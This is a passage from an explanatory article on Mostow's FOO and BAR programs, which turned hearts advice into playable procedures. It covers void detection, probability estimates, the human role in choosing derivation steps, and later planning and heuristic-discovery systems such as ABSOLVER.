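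In other positions, the procedures can give different results. In the table, "low" means the lowest card the player has in the suit, and "safe" means certain to avoid points in the current trick.

| The player's position | Low-card rule | Search for safe cards |
|---|---|---|
| Third to play after the seven and jack of hearts; holds the 4, 10 and king | The 4 | The 4 and the 10 |
| Third to play after the three of hearts and a discarded club; holds the 4, 10 and king | The 4 | None |
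| Leading, when the trick may have points | A low card, in a suit of his choice | Usually none |
| Void in the suit led | Does not apply | Every legal card |
| Last to play in a club trick without points; holds the ace and three of clubs | Does not apply | Both clubs |

The third row shows the main drawback of requiring certainty. A player who leads even the two of spades wins the trick if all three opponents are void in spades, and they may throw hearts on it. This would be very unlucky, but the search cannot rule it out without more information about their hands. It could examine up to 157,950 tricks for the leader and return nothing.

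The blank for what to try first is useful here because the procedure can reject a card as soon as it finds one bad trick. It should start with the replies most likely to produce one. For a led card, these are three discards that include a heart or the queen of spades. In the best case, the leader's search would end after nine tricks, one for each card in his hand. He would learn much sooner that no lead is certain to be safe, but he would still have to choose a card to lead.

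Under the low-card rule, he would lead low, which improves his chances without guaranteeing anything. A sensible player would play a safe card if the search found one and play low otherwise. But FOO derived the two procedures separately and had no way to combine them like this.

The search has an advantage when it finds several safe cards, since the third player can then play the ten and keep the four for later. The encoded advice gives him no reason to prefer the ten, but a person could add that preference by setting the order in which the procedure tries cards. If it began with the player's highest heart and stopped at the first safe one, it would reject the king and return the ten, which Ellman's imaginary student would also play.

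Fürnkranz and colleagues regard Mostow's advice about choosing cards as a "plausible move generator", because a piece of advice may select several cards, or even every legal one. In the last two rows of the table, the search selects every legal card.

The search could have looked further ahead if the person encoding the advice had written the whole hand in place of `(trick)`. A state would then include the later tricks, and the test would come at the end of the hand. But the player's nine cards alone can be played in as many as 362,880 orders, before counting the opponents' choices. Confining the advice to one trick made the search small enough to be practical.

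The person choosing FOO's transformation rules, not the advice itself, determined whether "avoid taking points" became a search or a rule about low cards. He decided this before a hand was dealt, without knowing whether the player would be leading or playing last. Mostow later wrote that BAR could also turn the same advice into very different procedures.

Ellman suggests that FOO and BAR could make this choice with the help of an example. Modified versions could take an example of a card that avoids taking points, and accept only a translation that would select that card. If a teacher playing third had played the ten, this requirement would rule out a procedure that always plays the lowest heart, but allow the search, which returns both the four and the ten.

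## Advice about cards the player cannot see

Because the opponents' hands are hidden, the search for safe cards allowed for every card an opponent might hold. This works less well when the advice is about the hidden hands themselves. Mostow introduced BAR with the advice "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left". The advice is sensible because an opponent who is void in the suit led can throw a heart or the queen of spades on the trick, and the leader may then win it. But the leader can't see which opponents are void.

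### Hidden information and vagueness

The word "low" in the earlier rule caused a different problem, because the player could see his ten of hearts and still not know whether it counted as low. Seeing the other hands would have told him whether the ten was safe, but somebody would still have had to define "low." An opponent is void in clubs if he has none, so after the hand the players can go back over the tricks and agree on every lead that broke the advice.

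Plenty of advice outside card games is also clear but hard to follow because some information is missing. Ellman (1989), in *Integrated Analytic and Empirical Learning of Approximations for Intractable Theories*, compares the incomplete information in hearts to planning a trip on the New York subway, where nobody can predict exactly when a train will come. A traveller told to "take whichever line gets you there first" understands the advice but can't be sure which line that is.

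Replacing "low" with "below the eight" means choosing a meaning for the word, but a replacement for "some opponent is void" can be factually wrong. It can indicate a void that does not exist, so that the player avoids a suit he could have led, or miss a real void, so that he leads a suit the advice forbids.

FOO's rule about possibility, which worked fairly well for "the trick has points", does badly here. It would produce "don't lead a suit in which some opponent may be void". This never misses a void, but for most of the hand the player can't rule one out in any suit, and he has to lead something. He can rule one out only in unusual positions, such as when each opponent has two cards left and five of the six unseen cards are clubs. Any two opponents can then hold at most four of the clubs, so the third must have one.

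Mostow's thesis contains more useful replacements, which Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase. Five of its eleven pieces of advice help the player infer facts about the game from his own hand and the earlier play, such as whether an opponent is void. These five don't recommend a card, so the player needs other advice to act on what he has inferred.

### When an opponent fails to follow suit

If somebody leads a diamond and the opponent on the left plays a heart, that opponent has no diamonds, because the rules oblige him to play one if he can. Nobody picks up new cards during the hand, so he will have none for the rest of it. These two steps let the player replace a question about hidden cards with one about past play, namely whether this opponent has ever failed to follow the suit.

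The player only needs to record a yes or a no for each opponent in each suit. That makes eight entries in Mostow's three-player game and twelve with four players. He can forget which card the opponent threw and in which trick.

If everyone obeys the rules, this test never reports a void that isn't there. It would be wrong about an opponent who overlooked a diamond in their hand and played another suit. Card players call this mistake a revoke, and the others usually notice it only when the opponent plays the diamond later. A program that runs the game can prevent revokes by rejecting the illegal card.

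The test misses some voids. An opponent who follows suit with his last diamond looks the same as one who has three more, and someone dealt no diamonds gives no sign of it until a player leads the suit. The warning to avoid diamonds can also come too late, because the opponent may reveal the void by discarding the queen of spades, which gives thirteen points to whoever takes the trick.

### When every card of the suit is accounted for

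The second test is whether all the cards of a suit are, in the words of Fürnkranz and colleagues, "out or in the player's hand", where "out" means already played. If the player has seen nine clubs played and holds the other four, no opponent has a club. This test needs no misplay or discard by an opponent.

The reasoning goes through a condition stronger than the one in the advice:

```
; reconstructed, in plain English
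some opponent has no club            (what the advice asks about)
no opponent has a club               (a stronger condition)
I hold or have seen every club       (the same condition, in a form I can check)
```

The last two lines agree because every card is in the player's hand, in another hand, or already played. The player has to keep a running total of the cards played in each suit, including discards. Another piece of Mostow's advice, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call "Count Cards Out", provides these totals. The player adds the number of cards he holds in a suit to that suit's total and checks whether the sum is thirteen.

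Any void the player reports is real as long as his count is accurate. If he forgets a discarded club, his total is too low and he may miss a void. If he counts a club twice, he may report a void that doesn't exist.

Even a perfect count misses most voids, because the test reports a void only when every opponent is void, while the advice applies when any one of them is. A better test, based on the rules of the game, is to report a void as soon as there are fewer unseen clubs than opponents. If three opponents have only two clubs between them, at least one has none. This test uses the same totals and is just as certain, but it doesn't show which opponent is void.

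In three-player games, players usually remove a card or set one aside because fifty-two cards do not divide evenly by three. If the spare card is a face-down club, the player will never account for all thirteen clubs, so the test for a full count will never detect a void in clubs.

Neither test gives false alarms when the players obey the rules and the count is right, so a player can use both and treat a suit as dangerous if either detects a void. Fürnkranz and colleagues combined them this way for one of their learning players. The combination still misses an opponent who has run out of clubs without revealing it while the others have several left.

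### Estimating the chance of a void

In those cases, the player has to accept some uncertainty. FOO had a rule that could replace a condition with the statement that it is highly probable, but none of the eleven pieces in the paraphrase by Fürnkranz and colleagues estimates a probability. The following position is an illustration, not one of Mostow's examples.

Five tricks of a four-player game are over, everyone has eight cards left, and the player is about to lead. Clubs have been played on only one trick, when all four players followed suit, and the player still holds four. That accounts for eight clubs, so the other five are among the 24 cards he hasn't seen. Nobody has failed to follow a club lead, and the count is short of thirteen, so neither test detects a void.

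Assume that every way of dealing the 24 unseen cards into three hands of eight is equally likely. There are about 9.5 billion ways, but the player doesn't have to go through them, since only the positions of the clubs matter. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The five clubs can occupy C(24, 5) = 42,504 different sets of places in the opponents' hands. A given opponent is void if all five are among the sixteen places in the other two hands, which can happen in C(16, 5) = 4,368 ways. His chance of being void is therefore:

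```
C(16, 5) / C(24, 5)  =  4,368 / 42,504  =  about 0.10
```

The advice concerns all three opponents. Adding the cases in which each is void gives 3 × 4,368 = 13,104, but this counts a deal twice if two opponents are void. Two are void only when the third has all five clubs, which can happen in 3 × C(8, 5) = 168 ways. Subtracting these leaves 12,936 cases out of 42,504, so the probability that at least one opponent is void is about 0.30.

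So the chance that leading a club would break the advice is nearly one in three, in a position where both tests report nothing. The same calculation for other numbers of unseen clubs shows how late the full count gives its warning:

| Unseen clubs among the 24 cards | Does the full count report a void? | Chance that a given opponent is void | Chance that some opponent is void |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
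| 1 | No | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 0.43 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 8 | No | 0.02 | 0.05 |

To make this estimate, the player has to record how many cards in the suit are unseen and how many cards each hand holds. He also needs a rule for using the result, and any such rule can lead him to play a suit in which an opponent is void or to avoid one in which nobody is. If he avoids suits in which the chance of a void is above one half, he will lead the club, and about three times in ten some opponent will be void. If he sets the limit at one quarter, he will avoid clubs here, and about seven times in ten he will have done so unnecessarily.

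The player could instead set no limit and lead the suit with the smallest chance of a void. If eight diamonds are unseen and he knows nothing else about them, a diamond is a much better lead by this measure than a club. This turns the adviser's prohibition into a preference, so the player always has something to lead.

### Evidence from play

Hands are not equally likely once players have started choosing cards. Ellman lists equal likelihood among the general simplifying assumptions that a program can adopt to make a calculation manageable, even though they are not strictly true. In the club example, what the player has seen in the other suits could change the estimate a lot.

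Suppose eight of the 24 unseen cards are diamonds, and one opponent has already failed to follow a diamond lead. His eight cards must all come from the sixteen unseen cards that are not diamonds, and five of those are clubs. The chance that he has no club falls from about 0.10 to C(11, 8) / C(16, 8), or about 0.01. But he probably holds more of the clubs, which leaves fewer for the other two opponents. Their chances of being void in clubs rise to about 0.20 each. The chance that at least one opponent is void in clubs rises from 0.30 to 0.40, so the failure to follow diamonds shows that clubs are more dangerous too.

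This calculation still uses only the rules about following suit. An opponent's choice among his legal cards is evidence too. Go back to the original position and suppose that one opponent played last in the club trick, which had no points, and put down the four. Many players would have used the chance to get rid of a high club. Perhaps the four was the only one he had. If he now has no clubs, he was certain to play the four. Say that a player with other clubs would have played it one time in five. The estimate for this opponent becomes:

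```
0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.2)  =  about 0.36
```

The one-in-five figure is a guess about how people play. A cautious opponent might have kept his high clubs to avoid leading the next trick, and then the player could infer much less about his hand from the four. To use this evidence, the player has to remember who played which card and when, and he needs some idea of his opponents' habits. His estimate can be wrong because he has misjudged those habits, even if his memory and arithmetic are perfect.

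Later programs for other card games made this sort of inference practical. In bridge, the declarer plays both his own hand and his partner's, and an opponent leads the first card. *StarAI* (2020) describes a model of what the declarer can learn from that lead when 26 cards are hidden from him. Considering only the suit led makes the calculation much smaller. With ten hidden cards in that suit, a personal computer took less than 30 seconds to work out the chance that the opponent who led held each one.

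*Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* (2019) applies the idea to Skat, a German game for three players. Its method uses the history of moves to predict where individual cards are, and these predictions considerably improved the play of simple search programs. This is good evidence that opponents' choices reveal useful information, at least in Skat.

*Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (2019) points out a weakness of predicting cards one at a time: whether a player holds one card depends heavily on which others he holds. The club example shows how large the resulting error can be. Each unseen club has a two-in-three chance of being outside a given opponent's hand. Treating the five clubs as independent gives him a chance of (2/3)^5, or about 0.13, of being void, but the correct figure is 0.10. The chance that at least one opponent is void becomes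 0.38 instead of 0.30. The error arises because his hand contains exactly eight cards, so each club he lacks makes him slightly more likely to hold the next. The 2019 method avoids this error by estimating the probability of a complete arrangement of the cards, but it runs much more slowly than predicting each card separately.

### Flushing the queen of spades

Some advice about hidden cards needs no estimate. Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase "flush the queen" as advice to lead spades as long as the queen of spades is not out. The aim is to make whoever holds the queen run out of other spades. An opponent with the queen and two lower spades can play the low ones on the first two spade leads but must play the queen on the third.

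A player can't see whether an opponent has the queen, and he can't check earlier tricks if they are face down, so he has to remember whether the queen has been played. A single yes-or-no entry is enough, provided he updates it after every trick, including those in which someone discarded the queen on another suit. If the queen hasn't been played and isn't in his hand, an opponent must have it, assuming every card was dealt and he has remembered correctly.

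It is certain because the advice treats the opponents as a group. The player knows which cards they hold between them, since these are the cards he hasn't seen. He doesn't know how those cards are split among the hands, and whether a particular opponent is void depends on the split.

A memory lapse can cause either mistake. A player who missed the queen when it was played will keep leading spades for no reason. A player who wrongly believes the queen has been played will stop too early, and may later lead a high spade and take the queen.

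Taken literally, the paraphrased advice also applies to the player who holds the queen, but leading his other spades would use up the cards he could play instead of the queen. A separate test in Mostow's collection, "Queen Out", covers this case by checking whether the queen is in the player's own hand or already out. A sensible player would flush the queen only if neither is true.

"Safely flush the queen" adds that the spade led should be lower than the queen. If the player leads the king, an opponent whose only spade is the queen must play it, and the player takes thirteen points unless someone plays the ace. If the player leads the nine, he can't win the queen, because whoever holds it must follow suit, and the queen beats the nine. This is true whichever opponent has the queen and however many spades that opponent has left. The player can still take hearts, though, if the queen's holder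 plays a spade below the nine and the other opponents have no spades.

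## Why the derivations were long and a person chose the steps

The advice to flush the queen fits in one sentence, and a card player can see in less than a minute why it works. Turning advice of this kind into a procedure could take FOO more than 100 rule applications, and a person selected each rule.

As Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase them, the eleven pieces of advice in Mostow's thesis cover eight different aims or questions, because two are versions of "avoid taking points" and three are ways of telling whether an opponent is void. They add that a really good player would need more advice, for example on winning the jack of diamonds or shooting the moon. With FOO, each addition would have required another derivation, with a person again choosing the steps.

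### Where the steps went

The lines that *Example Learning System* prints from the low-card derivation hide a good deal of work. After FOO had matched the two expressions about taking a card, it was left with a statement that some played card is the same as some point card and that I am the winner. A person sees at once that this means "I win and the trick has points". A program with only general rules has to do something like this:

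```
; reconstructed; W stands for (= (trick-winner) me)
   (exists c1 (cards-played) (exists c2 (point-cards) (and W (= c1 c2))))
1. (exists c1 (cards-played) (and W (exists c2 (point-cards) (= c1 c2))))
2. (exists c1 (cards-played) (and W (in c1 (point-cards))))
3. (and W (exists c1 (cards-played) (in c1 (point-cards))))
4. (and W (exists c1 (cards-played)
            (in c1 (set-of c (cards) (has-points c)))))
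5. (and W (exists c1 (cards-played)
            (and (in c1 (cards)) (has-points c1))))
6. (and W (exists c1 (cards-played) (has-points c1)))
7. (and W (have-points (cards-played)))
```

Steps 1 and 3 move `W` out of a statement about a card, because `W` doesn't mention that card. Step 2 replaces "the same as some member of the set" with "in the set". Step 4 replaces `point-cards` with its definition, and step 5 replaces membership of the resulting set with the condition that defines it. Step 6 drops the requirement that `c1` be a card, since every card played is one. Step 7 replaces a long phrase with the term it defines.

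The steps are small because the rules have to work in any domain. The rule behind steps 1 and 3 would also turn "there is a guest such that it is Tuesday and the guest is a vegetarian" into "it is Tuesday and there is a vegetarian guest", so the rule can't rely on how hearts works to skip steps.

If a single rule turned "avoid taking points" into "play a low card", the programmer would have done the operationalizing, and the rule would be useless for anything else. The small rules can be reused. For example, "get the lead", which Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase as playing a card that takes the current trick, requires nearly the opposite of playing a low card. Its derivation would still have to get from the winner of the trick to the highest card of the suit led, and the same unfolding rule can do that.

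The definitions also add steps because they refer to one another. The winner of a trick is the player who played the highest card in the suit led, and the suit led is the suit of the first card. Replacing a term with its definition usually produces a longer expression that then has to be simplified.

Many steps only prepare the expression for a more useful rule. In the example, FOO could not fold the phrase about points into `have-points` while `W` was still in the middle of it. It also had to unfold both "take points" and "take a trick" before the two were similar enough to match.

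### Too many applicable rules

Early in the derivation, the advice read `(achieve (not (during (trick) (take-points me))))`. The person could have unfolded `trick` or `take-points`, or fitted the whole expression into the search schema. They could also have used either of the rules that replace a condition with the statement that it is possible or that it is highly probable. The person had at least five choices at this step, not counting the different parts of the expression a rule could apply to.

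Some choices make little difference. Unfolding `trick` and then `take-points` gives the same result as unfolding them in the opposite order. Others ruin the derivation. Using the rule about possibility too early could produce this:

```
; reconstructed
(achieve (possible (not (during (trick) (take-points me)))))
```

The player now has to choose a card that might let him avoid taking points. He can follow this advice, so it is operational, but it rules out almost no cards. With the seven and the jack of hearts on the table, he could still play the king, because the last player might have the ace. The same rule did much less harm later in the derivation, when the person applied it only to whether the trick has points.

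Trying every sequence of rules would not have been practical. If *b* rules apply at every step, a derivation of *n* steps has *bⁿ* possible sequences. The number of applicable rules would vary from step to step, but as an illustration, five choices at each of ten steps give 9,765,625 sequences. Twenty steps give about 95 trillion, and a computer checking a million a second would need about three years to try them all. For a hundred steps, the number of sequences has 70 digits.

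This overstates the number of different results, because many sequences perform the same steps in a different order. A program that recognized expressions it had already reached could avoid repeating some of the work. It would need to recognize them anyway, because folding and unfolding undo each other and the program could otherwise alternate between them forever.

Combining small steps into larger ones can greatly reduce the search for a derivation, but only if someone picks the right combinations. Suppose a program has five rules and the derivation takes twenty steps, which gives about 95 trillion possible sequences. If a programmer adds five combined rules, each replacing four steps, and they are exactly the ones the derivation needs, the program has ten choices at each of five steps, or 100,000 sequences. If the programmer instead adds every possible combination of four steps, the program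 has 625 combined rules to choose from at each of the five steps, which again gives about 95 trillion sequences.

### No measure of progress

A program can manage with many choices if it can measure which ones bring it closer to its goal. FOO had no such measure, and the obvious candidates do badly on the low-card derivation. For some lines of that derivation, the table gives the number of symbols, excluding parentheses, and lists what a player choosing a card may be unable to tell.

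| Line in the derivation | Symbols | What the player may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The encoded advice | 4 | Whether he will take points |
| After unfolding `avoid` and `trick` | 13 | Whether he will take points; who will win |
| After unfolding "take points" and "take a trick" | 15 | Which cards will be in the trick; who will win |
| "Do not win a trick that has points" | 8 | Whether the trick will have points; who will win |
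| The finished rule | 11 | Nothing, once "low" has a definition |

A program that chose steps to shorten the expression would have stopped at the first line. Counting the unknowns is more sensible, since the finished rule has none, but the count rises from one to two and stays there until the approximations near the end. For most of the derivation, the count would not help the program tell useful steps from useless ones.

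A program could recognize the end of a derivation by checking every term against a list of things the player can see and do. But the overly permissive advice about possibly avoiding points might also pass that check. To reject that advice, the program would need a way to judge how well the player would do by following it.

Dietterich and Bennett make this a general requirement for a program that improves a problem solver. The program needs some information about the utility function, which measures how good the resulting performance is, and a way to work out which changes would raise it. In their scheme, the function can reward both accuracy and efficiency, so a program could use it to decide whether a simpler rule justifies taking a few extra points. FOO had no such measure, so the person had to decide.

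### What the person contributed

Before the derivation, a person encoded the advice and supplied the definitions. During the derivation, they chose the order of the rules, which determined whether the result was a low-card rule or a search. They also decided which approximations to accept. As the example with `possible` shows, this meant judging whether to approximate at all and where in an expression an approximation would do little damage.

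The person also had to decide when to stop the derivation, which depends on who will use the result. For the last player in a trick, who can see the other cards played, "do not win a trick that has points" is already operational. A derivation for that player alone could have ended there, with no approximations, but the other players need the remaining steps.

BAR later cut the number of alternatives about a thousandfold compared with FOO, but Mostow still relied on the user to choose among its plans.

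### Who did the operationalizing?

One could object that the person really operationalized the advice and FOO did the clerical work. The person knew hearts, could see that the advice meant playing low, and may have picked rules until the program reached that result.

A rough calculation shows that the person's choices could have contained the whole result. Choosing one of five rules a hundred times can convey as much information as about 232 answers to yes-or-no questions. The finished low-card rule has eleven symbols, and if each comes from a vocabulary of fifty, spelling out the whole rule takes only about 62 such answers. We therefore can't conclude that the program contributed much just because each step was mechanical.

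But the person could not type in the result. They could only select a rule, and FOO worked out what followed from it, given the current expression and the definitions. Suppose someone changes one definition, so that the lowest card of the suit led takes the trick, and then selects the same rules in the same order. When FOO unfolds `trick-winner`, it gets a condition about the lowest card instead of the highest, and the derivation heads towards "play a high card". The person's choices are the same in both versions, so the definition must determine whether the player should play high or low, and FOO's rules carry it through to the finished procedure.

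A person also wrote the definitions, but a definition of who wins a trick is a fact about the game, and someone could write it without knowing how to play well. FOO was meant to turn such facts into a way of playing. It did the reasoning within each step, but a person chose the steps. Dietterich and Bennett describe operationalization as a search for a workable combination of agent, goal, environment and resource limits. By that description, the person searched among alternatives that FOO produced.

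Mostow and Hayes-Roth claimed no more than this. They called their approach "machine-aided" and presented techniques for performing the conversion mechanically, which is compatible with a person choosing among them. The RAND report by Hayes-Roth and colleagues also discussed the relative advantages of humans and machines in building intelligent systems. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the program more credit when they contrast the use of FOO's results with "manual" knowledge acquisition, although choosing a hundred steps by hand is also a lot of manual work, even if the program carries out each one.

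Elsewhere in the same paper, they place advice-taking within human-machine collaboration, which seems closer to the truth. They start from a weakness Arthur Samuel noticed while working on his checkers program. Such a program can learn how much weight to give each feature of a position, but a person has to select good features first. Some researchers tried to have programs build new features from simpler ones. With advice-taking, a person instead suggests what matters, such as whether an opponent is void, and the machine works out how to compute it.

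Deriving one rule with FOO took more work than writing it by hand. Anyone who plays hearts could write the low-card rule in a few minutes. The work would be easier to justify if someone could reuse the derivation after a change to the game. If the ten of clubs also carried a point, for example, the person could repeat the steps that lead to "do not win a trick that has points" without rethinking the choices, because none of those steps depends on which cards have points.

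### Beyond hearts

Norvig's *Review of Machine Learning* describes the idea behind Mostow's work as developing "domain-independent techniques for refining domain-specific knowledge". It is hard to judge from hearts alone whether FOO's rules were that general, because a rule that doesn't mention cards can still be in the program only because a card game needed it. A better test is to supply the definitions for an unrelated task and count the new rules someone has to write.

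Music composition, the other domain in which Mostow tried his programs, is a reasonable choice for this, because a melody has almost nothing in common with a trick except that someone builds it in steps. Here is an illustration, which is not one of Mostow's examples. A composer wants a melody of ten notes on fifteen white piano keys and gets the advice "avoid wide leaps", where a wide leap is a move of more than two keys. The definition of `avoid` from hearts works without any change:

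```
; illustration
(avoid (wide-leap) (melody))
```

The search schema also fits. A state is the melody so far, a step adds a note, and the test rejects any melody with a wide leap. The crudest version would generate 15^10, or about 577 billion, melodies. The rule that moves conditions from the test to the generator would limit the program to notes within two keys of the last one. There are at most five such notes, so the program would generate at most 15 × 5^9, or about 29 million, melodies.

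This example would barely test the rules for hidden information. A composer chooses every note and can see all the earlier ones, so the derivation need not replace a condition with the statement that the condition is possible. Testing those rules fairly would require another task in which someone has to act on incomplete information.

FOO could also handle a wide range of advice. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare it with a 1994 system by Gordon and Subramanian, which turned high-level advice into rules linking particular situations to basic actions. They consider Mostow's idea of advice much broader, because it includes advice on how to describe a situation as well as on what to do. FOO could apply the same general rules to "avoid taking points", which leads to a choice of card, and to the question of whether an opponent is void, which leads to a yes or no answer.

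## How BAR planned a derivation

Someone guiding FOO often had to unfold a definition to prepare for a rule that would become useful only several steps later. Mostow wrote BAR to do some of this looking ahead. BAR still rewrote advice with transformation rules, but it also looked for plans, or outlines of a derivation, and the user chose among them. Mostow used two methods from existing problem solvers: means-ends analysis and planning with simplified descriptions (which he called planning in an abstraction space).

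### Choosing a step for what it removes

Means-ends analysis chooses each step to reduce a known difference between the current situation and the goal. Ellman describes a small problem for STRIPS, a robot-planning program from the early 1970s. The robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have the box in room 1. The robot can go through a door, with or without pushing a box.

The difference here is the location of the box. Only pushing changes that, so the plan must include pushing the box from room 2 into room 1. The robot can't do this yet because it is in the wrong room. Going through the door removes this new difference. The finished plan is to go through the door and push the box into room 1.

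To reason like this, a program needs a record of which steps remove which differences. The General Problem Solver, the late-1950s program that made means-ends analysis well known, used a table that a person had written by hand, listing the steps relevant to each kind of difference. Such a table would have been a nuisance to maintain for FOO's rules. Anyone who added a rule would have had to check it against every kind of difference, and if they forgot an entry, the planner would never have used the rule to remove that kind of difference.

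BAR analysed the transformation rules themselves, without such a table, to find sequences that might help with the problem at hand. Mostow could therefore add a rule without changing the planner.

This is possible because a program can compare the expression that a rule replaces with the expression it puts there, and so find out what the rule removes and what it introduces. The rules below illustrate the idea in plain English and are not BAR's own:

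```
; illustration
A. some member of a group has a property  ->  every member has it
B. x is in one part of a collection       ->  x is in the collection, but in no other part
C. a condition holds                      ->  an earlier event showed that it holds
D. a condition holds                      ->  the condition may hold
```

For example, the advice not to lead a suit in which some opponent is void refers to an opponent's hand, and that reference is the difference to remove. Rule B can remove it by replacing "this card is in that hand" with a statement about all the other places where the card could be.

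For a single opponent, those places include the other opponents' hands, so the player still can't check the result. If the expression treats all the opponents' cards as one collection, the only other places are the player's own hand and the cards already played, and he can check both. Rule A helps because it replaces a statement about one opponent with a statement about all of them. The program needs no information about why card players count cards to work out that A followed by B might remove the difference.

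The comparison only finds rules that might help. Rule D also turns the advice into something the player can check, but the resulting advice, "don't lead a suit in which some opponent may be void", would rule out nearly every lead.

### Planning with less detail

The second method also came from work on robots. Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, presented ABSTRIPS, a modified version of STRIPS that planned first with a rough description of the problem and then with increasingly detailed ones. In the example with the box, a rough description might ignore where the robot is, so the plan is to push the box into room 1. At the next level of detail, the program has to add a step that gets the robot into room 2. Sacerdoti reported that planning this way significantly increased problem-solving power. ABSTRIPS could also work out the levels of detail itself from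 the ordinary STRIPS description of a problem.

BAR's planner dealt with expressions where ABSTRIPS dealt with rooms and boxes. One way to simplify an expression is to keep only the source of the information it requires. The advice about voids then reduces to "one opponent's hand", and the illustrative rules give three plans:

| Plan | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| A, then B | One opponent's hand → all the opponents' cards → the player's own hand and the cards played |
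| C | One opponent's hand → an earlier trick |
| D | One opponent's hand → whatever lets the player rule out a void |

The first plan leads to the test of whether every card of the suit is accounted for, and the second to the test of whether an opponent has failed to follow suit. The third leads to the overcautious advice about suits in which an opponent may be void.

Suppose the user picks the first plan. The program then has to supply the detailed steps:

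```
; illustration
   (exists p (opponents) (void p s))
1. (forall p (opponents) (void p s))                               ; rule A
2. (forall p (opponents) (not (exists c (hand p) (in-suit c s))))  ; unfold void
3. (not (exists p (opponents) (exists c (hand p) (in-suit c s))))  ; rearrange
4. (not (exists c (opponents-cards) (in-suit c s)))                ; combine the hands
5. (not (exists c (cards) (and (not (in c (my-hand)))              ; rule B
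                               (not (in c (cards-out)))
                               (in-suit c s))))
6. (forall c (cards-in-suit s)                                     ; rearrange
     (or (in c (my-hand)) (in c (cards-out))))
```

The last line means "every card in the suit is in my hand or already played". The plan had two steps, but the derivation has six. Steps 2 to 4 are there because rule B requires a statement about where cards are, and line 1 only uses the word `void`. Means-ends analysis can also find these steps, by treating the form rule B requires as a goal.

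Some plans fail when the program tries to fill them in. In a three-player game with a spare card face down on the table, line 5 of rule B would have to mention that card, which the player can't see. The simplified description left out the spare card, so the problem appears only at this stage, and the program has to return to another plan.

Even so, planning can save a lot of work. A derivation of twenty steps with five choices at each has about 95 trillion possible sequences. Suppose a plan divides it into four stretches of five steps, and the next stretch can follow from any completion of the one before. The program can then search each stretch separately, examining at most 4 × 5⁵ = 12,500 sequences in total. Even if it had to fill in 625 plans before finding one that worked, it would examine fewer than eight million sequences.

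### A thousandfold reduction

Mostow reported that BAR reduced the number of alternatives by a factor of 10³, or one thousand, compared with its predecessor. (Some copies of his summary have lost the superscript and print "103".)

How much this reduction helped the user depends on what counts as an alternative. If an alternative is a complete sequence of rules, the reduction is smaller than it sounds. With five choices at each step, there are 625 possible sequences of four steps and 3,125 of five, so dividing the total by a thousand is like sparing the user four or five choices in a derivation that might need a hundred. If an alternative is one option at a single decision, a list of several thousand becomes a list of a few, which would help much more. Lists that long are conceivable in FOO, since many rules could apply to many parts of a long expression.

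On either reading, the figure measures the number of options, not the quality of the result. A planner that discarded the card-counting plan and kept the one about possible voids could achieve the same reduction. The figure also excludes the time the program spent planning.

Ellman raises a similar doubt about SOAR, a general problem-solving program that stores the results of its searches as new rules. These rules reduced the number of decisions SOAR had to make about what to do next, but Ellman questions whether that number is the right measure. Each decision may take longer when there are more rules to consult, so the hard work may only have moved to another part of the system. In BAR, some of it may have moved to the decisions left to the user. Choosing between two plans for detecting a void requires some idea of what each finished test will miss, which is harder than deciding whether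 to unfold a word.

Dietterich and Bennett call a goal "achievable" if the player can carry it out, and one version of a goal "more useful" than another if it leads to better play. The difference that BAR tried to remove concerns only achievability. A person still had to judge usefulness, as with FOO.

### A task with safer approximations

A few years later, Mostow and Armand Prieditis automated the choice of transformations for a narrower task, in which a poor choice could waste time but not produce a wrong answer. Their program, ABSOLVER, generated heuristics for puzzles and other search problems. A heuristic here is an estimate of how far a position is from the goal, which a search program uses to decide which positions to examine first. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the heuristic is "admissible", and standard search methods that use it are certain to find a shortest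 solution.

In the Eight Puzzle, for example, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three tray, and the player slides them into the blank space one at a time until they are in order. Suppose that tiles could slide over one another, so that the blank didn't matter. A tile two columns and one row away from its place would then need three moves. Adding up these distances for all eight tiles gives the Manhattan distance, a well-known heuristic. It is never more than the number of moves the real puzzle needs, because any solution to the real puzzle would also work in the easier one.

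Prieditis (1993), in *Machine Discovery of Effective Admissible Heuristics*, gives the general condition. A problem has a set of positions, a cost *c*(*s*, *t*) for moving from position *s* to position *t*, and a set *G* of goal positions. A transformation φ turns it into another problem, with costs *c*′ and goals *G*′. The transformation yields an admissible heuristic if it never raises a cost and never loses a goal:

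```
c'(φ(s), φ(t)) ≤ c(s, t)    for all positions s and t
φ(g) is in G'               for every g in G
```

Applying φ to every position in a lowest-cost solution to the original problem gives a solution to the new problem. The first condition ensures that no move costs more than before, and the second ensures that the last position is still a goal. The new problem's lowest-cost solution therefore costs no more than the original's.

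Prieditis proved that all the simplifying transformations in the program's catalogue, and combinations of them, meet these conditions. A program can therefore apply them in any order without anyone checking whether the approximation is acceptable, whereas FOO's rule about possibility came with no such guarantee.

The remaining difficulty is speed, since a heuristic is useless if computing it takes as long as solving the problem. Mostow and Prieditis (1989), in *Discovering admissible heuristics by abstracting and optimizing*, therefore followed each simplification with transformations that make the simplified problem faster to solve. In the Eight Puzzle, ignoring the blank initially increases the number of possible arrangements from 9! = 362,880 to 9⁸ = 43,046,721, because tiles can then share a space. But the tiles no longer get in each other's way, so the program can split the problem into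 eight separate ones with nine positions each, or 72 positions in total. After each move in the real puzzle, it only has to recalculate the distance for the tile that moved.

### From exhaustive search to means-ends analysis

The first version, ABSOLVER I, tried simplifications exhaustively until it found one it could speed up, but most problems had too many to search this way. Prieditis's description of the Eight Puzzle has twelve conditions that the program may drop, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Each further condition would double that number.

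Like BAR, ABSOLVER II used means-ends analysis. The goal was a problem that one of the speedups could handle, and the differences were whatever prevented this. For example, if two tiles could interfere because both needed the blank, the program dropped the conditions that mentioned the blank. It tried to drop as little as possible, because removing more detail generally makes the estimate less accurate.

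ABSOLVER II was less automatic than BAR in one respect, because it used a hand-written table of differences. Prieditis marked which simplifications were likely to make which speedups possible, based on experience working through the method by hand. Anyone who added a new transformation would have had to extend the table.

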